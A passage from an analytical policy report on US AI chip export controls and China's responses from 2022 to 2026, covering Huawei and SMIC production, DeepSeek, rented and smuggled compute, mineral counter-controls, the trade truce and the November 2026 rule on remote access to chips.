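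The Chinese state also funds the replacement of foreign chips. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The 2019 fund was 47% larger than the 2014 fund, and the 2024 fund was 69% larger than the 2019 fund. If the increase in 2024 had also been 47%, that fund would have been about 300 billion yuan, about 45 billion yuan ($6 billion) less than its actual size. Two increases are too few to establish a trend, and the 2019 fund came after the ZTE ban, so it may already reflect US restrictions. Local governments also spend heavily. But the figures suggest that China would have put a lot of money into chips even without the October 2022 controls.

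Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced machines however much they spend, because ASML has never shipped its extreme-ultraviolet ones to China. SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet machines, whose longer wavelength can't print the finest patterns in one pass, so it splits each dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. Every extra pass takes time and adds another chance of misalignment. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

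Faults matter more on larger chips. If they are spread evenly, the share of faultless chips falls exponentially as area increases. At 0.2 faults per square centimetre, for example, a piece of silicon of 665 square millimetres has a 26% chance of being faultless, and one of 400 square millimetres has a 45% chance. Huawei made roughly this reduction in size between the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and the Ascend 950 of 2026, probably to get more working chips from each wafer.

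Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while the comparable Nvidia system links 72. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes an analyst who puts the CloudMatrix system's price at $8 million, beyond the reach of smaller Chinese developers. Linking so many also uses up chips that China is already short of.

### What DeepSeek showed

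Developers can also find training methods that need less compute. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a low-precision format that runs faster, and reorganised how data moved between chips to cope with the H800's slow connections. The final training run used 2,048 H800s for about two months.

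A Brookings commentary from January 2025, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by teaching engineers to do more with less. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had made a similar case, using the example of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a leading Chinese model that ran on H20s. It argued that more efficient methods had eroded the lead the controls were meant to protect.

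But both developers used American chips they could buy legally. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100, so DeepSeek's success is stronger evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule than of an ability to work without Nvidia. DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

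Lennart Heim, who studied compute policy at RAND, has argued that efficiency gains help the side with more compute at least as much as the side with less. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them on far larger clusters. A compute shortage also hinders running many experiments and serving millions of users more than it hinders training one good model. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher who studies Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that limited compute was one reason Chinese developers focused on efficiency, along with limited capital and Beijing's priorities. The controls probably sped up work on efficiency, but nobody knows by how much.

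### Beijing starts to refuse

For years, Chinese companies bought whatever chips Washington allowed, but this changed with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion when the United States restricted the chip in 2025. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and the company then announced that the government would grant licences. Chinese regulators responded by banning imports of the H20 and another Nvidia chip with reduced performance, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

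In November 2025 Chinese officials reportedly told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. In December officials reportedly began requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. They did not publish the rule, and they made exceptions for advanced production lines that still needed foreign machines. The two measures guaranteed customers for Chinese chip designers and toolmakers.

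In December 2025 Washington offered China the H200, which was almost six times as powerful as the H20, but Beijing let in very few. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies that they could have fewer than 200,000 in total for training and should prefer Chinese chips for running models. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of the chips the United States had licensed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

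By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Withholding approval was expensive for Chinese developers. An eight-chip H200 server was offered in mainland China for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier. The chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

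Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, has argued for refusing foreign chips on the grounds that the supply of Chinese ones is guaranteed, though he concedes that they are less powerful, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report of his remarks. A company that designs its data centres and software around a chip needs to know that it can still buy the chip in three years. Washington could not offer that assurance, since it had banned the H20 and then reversed the ban within about three months. In January 2026 it licensed H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on Chinese access to rented chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that this combination sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

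Beijing's refusal keeps powerful chips away from Chinese developers. That helps Washington for now if its aim is delay, but it is a serious setback if the aim is to keep China dependent on American technology.

### What China can make

Huawei is increasing production quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving quickly too. Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed.

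| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million | 4% |
| H100-equivalents, 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | 1% |

Huawei's chips are still much slower than Nvidia's, although the chip counts alone would suggest that Huawei is catching up. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and has less than a sixth of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei does much better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a trained model. At an assumed price of $20,000, the better version of the 950 provides as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

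Much of this output has also depended on foreign parts. ITIF cites Huawei's Ascend chips as a successful substitution because TSMC made the original in 2019 and Huawei then moved production to mainland China. ITIF expected the Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100. A later teardown found TSMC silicon and South Korean memory inside the 910C, whose rated arithmetic speed is about three-quarters of the H100's. Part of the apparent substitution relied on evading the controls, which let Huawei stockpile more than 2.9 million pieces of TSMC-made silicon, according to an estimate cited by The Decoder.

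Memory is now the main limit on China's production of AI chips. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, of which about 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 750,000 will use slower memory, and 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, only a fifth of the HBM3 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT produces is usable.

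Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* reports revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with about 91% of sales in China. SMIC's plants are nearly full, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of over a year for the latest chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 would be enough to make millions of dies a month for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. If that is right, more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would increase Huawei's AI chip output more than another SMIC factory would.

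Estimates of market share differ because they count different things. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Another analyst estimates that Nvidia alone had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. TrendForce (2026) also expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the high-end chip market in 2026, while the bank UBS doesn't expect Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors until 2028.

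Market share is a poor test of backlash. Suppose China buys 60 units of foreign compute and 40 units of domestic compute. If a ban removes 40 of the foreign units, the domestic share rises from 40% to 67%, even though China buys no more domestic compute than before and 40% less compute in total.

ChinaTalk's estimate of total compute avoids this problem. It puts the compute available to China in early 2026 at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had produced. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models needed, gave nearly the same total.

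| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese brands | 904,000 | 32% | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 16% | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

About half of China's compute thus came from renting or smuggling. The smuggling figure may be too low, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

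The importance of rented chips became obvious in November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the change "sets everyone back in China". The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Moonshot, a developer that relies heavily on overseas computing, expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access completely. A person who knew its operations said that capacity within China could not make up for the loss. Some of the expected delay is due to American companies making it harder to train on their models' answers.

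These complaints are good evidence that Chinese chips had not replaced foreign ones four years after the 2022 controls. They also show the pressure to switch to Chinese chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes a Shanghai investor who called the measures a "total lockdown" in the short term and a huge boost to replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. Alibaba was already training its next models on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly trying Huawei's again.

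### Whether controls made firms more inventive

Patent applications are one measure of whether American restrictions made Chinese firms more inventive. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared applications before and after the restrictions, in affected and unaffected fields of technology, and across patent offices. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to those at the European and world patent offices. Applications at those offices also fell, which the study attributes to Chinese firms having less reason to innovate as their American market shrank.

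This counts against the idea that controls simply spur innovation, but companies file patents abroad mainly where they hope to sell. A Chinese chipmaker that gives up on American customers may stop filing in the United States while inventing more than before. Chinese patents with foreign filings are also unusual. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific origins of 6.7 million Chinese patents, and those it could link to research through foreign filings make up only 1% of the total.

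The effect on sellers is similarly uncertain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in 2024 that lost Chinese sales would leave American chip companies with less money for research. That year it also published a study of thirty firms that found no negative effect on innovation. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American suppliers hit by export controls had lost about $130 billion in market value. Investors therefore expected substantial losses, but by 2024 AI companies elsewhere were buying nearly everything Nvidia could make, which helped protect its research budget.

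### How much delay the controls have bought

Critics and defenders of chip controls agree more about restricting chipmaking machines than about restricting chips. ITIF, which opposes broad limits on chip sales, wants to keep the machines out of China. CEPA accepts that controls can provide a temporary head start. Brookings argues that a shortage of American chips creates customers for Huawei, and that Huawei's large base of phones and other devices abroad would then help it sell AI systems there. That could happen eventually, but Huawei's Eric Xu admits that the company can't yet meet demand in China.

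Defenders of the controls answer that selling chips to China would not slow Chinese chipmakers. One of them, the Institute for Progress, argues that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so each imported chip adds to the country's compute, and that Beijing would reserve customers for domestic chipmakers whatever Washington did. It estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI compute as China in 2026 without American exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unlimited H200 sales. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, and David Feith stress that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in chip performance is growing.

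Some of these people have money at stake, or depend on people who do. Nvidia lost billions of dollars in sales and has lobbied hard to get them back, so Jensen Huang's warnings that China is close behind are not neutral. Technology companies help fund ITIF, and CEPA's article is by a writer who held a fellowship sponsored by Google, which competes with Nvidia and also rents out Nvidia's chips. On the other side, American AI developers such as Anthropic support the controls and would gain from weaker Chinese rivals.

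Beijing's refusal of the H200 is a problem for both sides of the debate. Brookings expected sales to weaken China's incentive to build its own chips, and the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers. The institute was right that Beijing would protect domestic chipmakers regardless of US sales, but Beijing may have adopted that policy because of the US restrictions on ZTE and Huawei. A country that has reorganised its industry around the risk of being cut off won't necessarily change back when sales resume, so the small effect of lifting a control doesn't prove that imposing it mattered little.

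By a rough comparison, Huawei's AI chips have gone from about level with Nvidia's to about four years behind since Huawei lost TSMC as a manufacturer. On paper, the Ascend 910 that TSMC made in 2019 had about four-fifths of the arithmetic speed of the A100 that Nvidia released a year later. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to a chip that Nvidia shipped in late 2024. Nvidia's spending during the AI boom explains some of this decline, but the loss of TSMC probably explains more.

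The gap in supply is also large. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. China used to provide a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it had kept that share, it could have bought more compute in 2028 than Huawei would make in 2030. By this measure the delay is at least two years, but the estimate depends on long-range forecasts, and Beijing's own decisions now cause some of the delay.

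The delay in AI models has been much shorter. Before the November rule, the best Chinese models were about six months behind American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be as long as nine months. Renting, smuggling and efficient training evidently made up for much of the missing hardware.

Judged by their aim of delaying China, the controls have met strong resistance but have not yet caused backlash. They have done much worse at keeping China as a customer. Backlash could still come in the 2030s if Chinese factories built because of the controls start producing advanced chips in volume.

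The most useful figure for judging this will be Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 from Chinese memory and SMIC silicon alone, once the foreign stockpiles have run out. If it stays near 1 million H100-equivalents a year, the delay is real and probably long. If it reaches 10 million, Epoch AI's forecast is badly wrong and the critics' case becomes much stronger. The proportion of working chips at SMIC and CXMT would indicate this earlier, but neither company publishes it. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. SMIC's investment plans from before 2020 would also help by showing how much of its present capacity it meant to build anyway.

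## China's counter-restrictions and the trade truce, 2023 to 2026

China may need until the 2030s to replace foreign chips, but it could retaliate against US chip restrictions much sooner by limiting exports of materials that American manufacturers need. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and most of its refined rare earths. In 2023 the Chinese government began requiring licences to export some of these materials, and in 2025 it used the licence requirements to make the United States suspend one of its own export controls.

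### From a licence rule to a ban

In July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and night-vision lenses. The commerce ministry cited national security and named no country. But the announcement came nine months after the American chip controls and days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, published its own limits on sales of chipmaking machines. No new American tariff came before it, so the chip controls are by far the most likely grievance behind the move.

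Officials can use a licence rule to stop trade without a ban by processing applications slowly. China exported no gallium or germanium in August 2023, though shipments later resumed. Beijing also learned from the applications which foreign companies used the materials and what for. It introduced similar rules for graphite in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024.

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, announced new limits meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to the United States. It also ordered stricter reviews of graphite sales and barred exports of dual-use goods,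 meaning civilian goods with military uses, to American military users. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the chip curbs, and the timing strongly supports this.

China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by The Straits Times. A ban would still do little overall damage, because industry uses only small amounts of some of these materials. In 2024 the Survey estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of its output, though chipmakers and defence contractors would bear much of that loss.

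Antimony also reached the United States through third countries despite the ban. Beijing had trouble policing those countries, as Washington had with chips. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years together.

### Rare earths, tariffs and the truce

China imposed most of its new controls in early 2025 in response to US tariffs. The Independent's *To hit back at the United States in their trade war* pairs the tariffs with China's responses. In February President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on China over the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and China put export controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. In March he imposed another 10%, and China added 15 American companies to its export control list. In April he announced tariffs on most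 of the world, and China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them.

The April controls hurt far more than the minerals ban. Car motors, jet engines and missiles depend on magnets that need small amounts of dysprosium and terbium to keep working at high temperatures. Carmakers can't ship a car that is missing even one small magnet, and in May Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

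The two governments cut their tariffs that month, but the Americans complained that magnets still weren't arriving. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up magnet licences and the United States lifted the new restrictions. In July the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for this, so the magnets may not have been decisive. Still, Beijing had introduced its magnet controls in response to tariffs and used them to win concessions on chips.

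China's October controls followed a new American export control, the affiliates rule. On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies, including thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. According to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026), China added five rare earths and dozens of pieces of refining technology to its control list on 9 October. It also announced extra scrutiny of sales for use in making semiconductors, and told foreign producers who used Chinese materials that they would need its permission too.

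| Date | Chinese measure | American action it followed | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Chip controls of October 2022 | Chips |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Memory and machine controls, one day earlier | Chips |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | First 10% tariff | Tariffs |
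| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Worldwide tariffs | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and a rule for foreign producers | Affiliates rule | Export controls |

The October measures were probably also meant to give China leverage before Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting, which was due at the end of the month. Such detailed lists take months to write, so officials must have started before the affiliates rule came out. Trump replied by threatening a further 100% tariff.

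Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. Trump trimmed his tariffs, and Xi promised to act against the fentanyl trade, resume buying American soybeans and keep exporting rare earths. China suspended its October controls for a year and later also suspended the December 2024 minerals ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. The April licensing system for rare earths stayed in place, so Beijing could still slow shipments without formally breaking the truce.

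The affiliates rule came closer to causing backlash than any other American measure in this exchange. Within six weeks of issuing it, the United States had suspended it, and China had a worldwide licensing system that it could revive at short notice. The United States seems to have ended up worse off than if it had never issued the rule. The rule's defenders could fairly answer that China would have introduced the October controls before the summit anyway.

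In the months that followed, each government mostly avoided provoking the other. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals moving. Washington also eased one restriction in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. When Xi visited the White House in September, the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026) reports.

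### Borrowed rules and suspicious chips

A restriction on goods made in many countries is hard to enforce without regulating foreign companies. The American foreign direct product rule, for example, cut Huawei off from TSMC, a Taiwanese company. China had condemned such extraterritorial rules for years before issuing its own in October 2025. Its measures would have required foreign companies to get Chinese approval to export magnets in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained that a South Korean phone maker would need Beijing's permission to sell phones to Australia.

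Beijing had been copying American tools since Trump's first trade war in 2018. The commerce ministry's Unreliable Entity List of 2020 resembles the US list of restricted companies, and a 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets officials freeze assets and deny visas, much as US departments do. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar of Chinese law quoted in The Independent, warns that one side may see a matching measure as reciprocity while the other sees it as escalation. If so, each government can believe it is only responding to the other.

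Checking where chips go also causes disputes. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known site. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 20 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 2,000 km away by cable. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen could not reply to a Singapore server in time. A smuggler can only make the reply slower. However, the test does not reveal who is renting the chip, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key.

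American officials see built-in checks on exported chips as a defence against smuggling, but a Chinese buyer may reasonably wonder what else a chip that reports to a foreign server can do. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, citing proposals in Congress that had not become law. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any, but the suspicion alone gave Chinese officials a reason to discourage purchases.

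Chinese regulators may have had reasons other than security for moving against the H20. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had said on television that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators acted partly for that reason. This fits the suggestion by Dafoe and his colleagues that public insults provoke. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, and would have welcomed a security scare that pushed buyers toward it.

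Smuggling cases involve third countries in the dispute. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about who would use servers they bought. Ministers said the servers had gone on to Malaysia. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a Texas-based network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips to China and other places. Workers had relabelled the chips with a fake company's name.

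On the day of that announcement, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. He was allowing sales of a chip that prosecutors were treating as a danger to national security, which is unlikely to have made the controls look more principled to Beijing. The case was also small. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

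### Punishing companies that obey

In April 2026 China made it riskier to comply with foreign restrictions. Its cabinet, the State Council, issued Decree 834 on supply chain security on 7 April and Decree 835 on foreign extraterritorial rules on 13 April. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reviewed both decrees article by article.

Decree 834 lets officials investigate and punish foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese ones or discriminate against them. It also restricts supply-chain information gathering in China that breaks Chinese law. Decree 835 lets the justice ministry declare a foreign rule improper and forbid anyone in China to obey it. A foreign company that helps carry out such a rule can go on a Malicious Entity List, which exposes it to asset freezes, fines and trade bans. Chinese companies harmed by someone else's compliance with a foreign rule can sue for damages. For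 the first time in this body of law, violations may bring criminal charges.

Suppose a Singapore company rents computing to a Chinese developer and has an office in Shanghai. Its American chip supplier asks who ultimately owns the developer. If the company investigates in China, it may break Decree 834, though Jones Day thinks the relevant article is aimed mainly at malicious collection of sensitive information. If it doesn't investigate, the supplier may stop shipping. If it drops the developer, the developer may sue it in a Chinese court, and once the justice ministry has condemned the American rule, officials could freeze the company's assets in Shanghai. The company may have no option that is clearly legal in both China and the United States.

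How often this happens depends on enforcement. Both decrees leave key terms undefined, so companies can't tell what is safe, and officials can spare firms that China needs. China has enforced older laws much more often, making 67 additions to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry used its 2021 rules for the first time to forbid compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese companies.

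Beijing invoked Decree 835 in May and August 2026 to forbid cooperation with European Union investigations of Chinese companies, according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), which sets out an American government advisory of 30 November. These early uses did not concern chips. The advisory also warns of four more decrees that, among other things, restrict transfers of technology and data, threaten companies that look for minerals elsewhere, allow exit bans on Chinese citizens who break export-control rules, and create ways to challenge foreign protections for chip designs.

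The advisory warns American companies that these risks "are not hypothetical", but it presents one side of a continuing dispute. The Korea Times' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026) quotes it as calling the decrees a threat to foreign ownership of property in China. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports Beijing's reply that the decrees did not single out any country and that Washington had a double standard after years of imposing its own export controls and sanctions.

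Even if Beijing rarely uses the decrees, they make American chip controls harder to enforce. The controls rely on companies to check their customers and turn some away. A company that fears punishment in China may check less carefully, or may leave China altogether, which Beijing doesn't want.

### The rule on rented chips

The truce faced its hardest test on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. These had multiplied after the 2022 controls. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the rankings of chip importers as companies there began serving Chinese customers who could not buy the chips themselves.

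The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other restricted countries. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, 750.

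The limit applies to the combined use of all a data centre's customers from the restricted countries, and it treats linked data centres as one. A developer could still do serious work below it. DeepSeek's two-month training run for V3 would have taken five or six months on 750 chips of the same speed. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad in early 2026. They could not keep that capacity under the limit, because they would have to spread it over more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

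According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the limit requires a supplier to find out whether Chinese companies own or control a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau says it will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect could range from a minor burden to a near-total ban.

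Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the deal involves only approved companies. The US Commerce Department threatens import restrictions and harsher chip rules against countries that tolerate evasion.

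Under some large exceptions, Chinese companies may still rent computing for systems that only recommend products or content, and may still use data centres in the United States. Washington may prefer to have the companies there because it can see what they do and cut them off, but a Chinese developer could well refuse to use US data centres for the same reason.

The bureau also claims that much of this was already illegal. A 2023 rule barred supplying chips "for an entity" based in China, and the bureau now says this always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It urges companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier advice that renting out computing was not an export. Companies that relied on that advice have learned that following the published rules may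 not protect them, which makes any future American assurance less valuable.

American supporters of the rule stress this continuity. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing gaps that China had exploited for years. This matters for the truce because closing a gap in existing rules arguably doesn't break a promise to hold off on new restrictions. A Bloomberg Economics analyst quoted in The Business Times thought the fallout could depend on whether Beijing accepted that argument.

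The rule could affect a large part of China's computing power. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. ChinaTalk's figures for early 2026 were 36% and 16%. The two sets aren't directly comparable, since one is a forecast and the other describes existing capacity, but both suggest that the government could do more by limiting rentals than by stopping smuggling. If it limits only rentals, smuggling will become more attractive.

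Malaysia and Singapore have large data-centre industries to protect, and both had begun cooperating with Washington before the rule. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and the week before the rule its trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that they would not let companies use the country to get round foreign export controls, though they had no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral rules. The new licences penalise both countries for diversion they were already trying to reduce, and exempt their American competitors. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times, calls that exemption proof that Washington wants commercial dominance as well as security. Washington would probably answer that it can supervise American companies more easily,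 but the exemption will also win those companies business.

### How Beijing answered

On 17 November China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction. The commerce ministry was more careful. It asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of departing from what the two leaders had agreed. Investors seemed to expect the rule to hurt Chinese developers and help Chinese chipmakers. Shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% that day, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

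Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on 19 November, for their third summit of the year. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, a rare honour for a foreign leader, and said they should keep disagreements they couldn't settle at once from escalating. According to NDTV, the two sides promised to cooperate on AI and drug control. The first reports mentioned no settlement of the chip dispute and no starting date for planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods.

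Beijing could then have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. VOA (2026) reports that the ordinary licence requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remained in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research group, told VOA that the extension was only for two months and would end at about the same time as the tariff deal.

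The short extension lets China threaten to bring back its minerals ban before many of its developers lose their rented chips. The truce expires on 10 January and the suspension of the ban on 27 January, but existing data centres have until 17 February to get American licences.

Relations were worsening again within a week. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. On 30 November, the day of the American advisory on the decrees, China announced export controls on certain walking robots, starting on 29 December. The controls cover robots that pass thresholds such as a top speed of 20 km/h, along with related joints, software and technology. The official reason, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that armies could use the robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal.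 The measure followed a recent ban on exports of tunnel-boring machines, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026).

The robot controls may have no purpose beyond the stated one. The United States also restricts dual-use machines, and China notified the countries with which it holds export-control talks. But China's gallium restrictions also began as a licence rule that cited national security and named no target. The Standard's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that China may intend to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage. As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

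### Restraint or waiting

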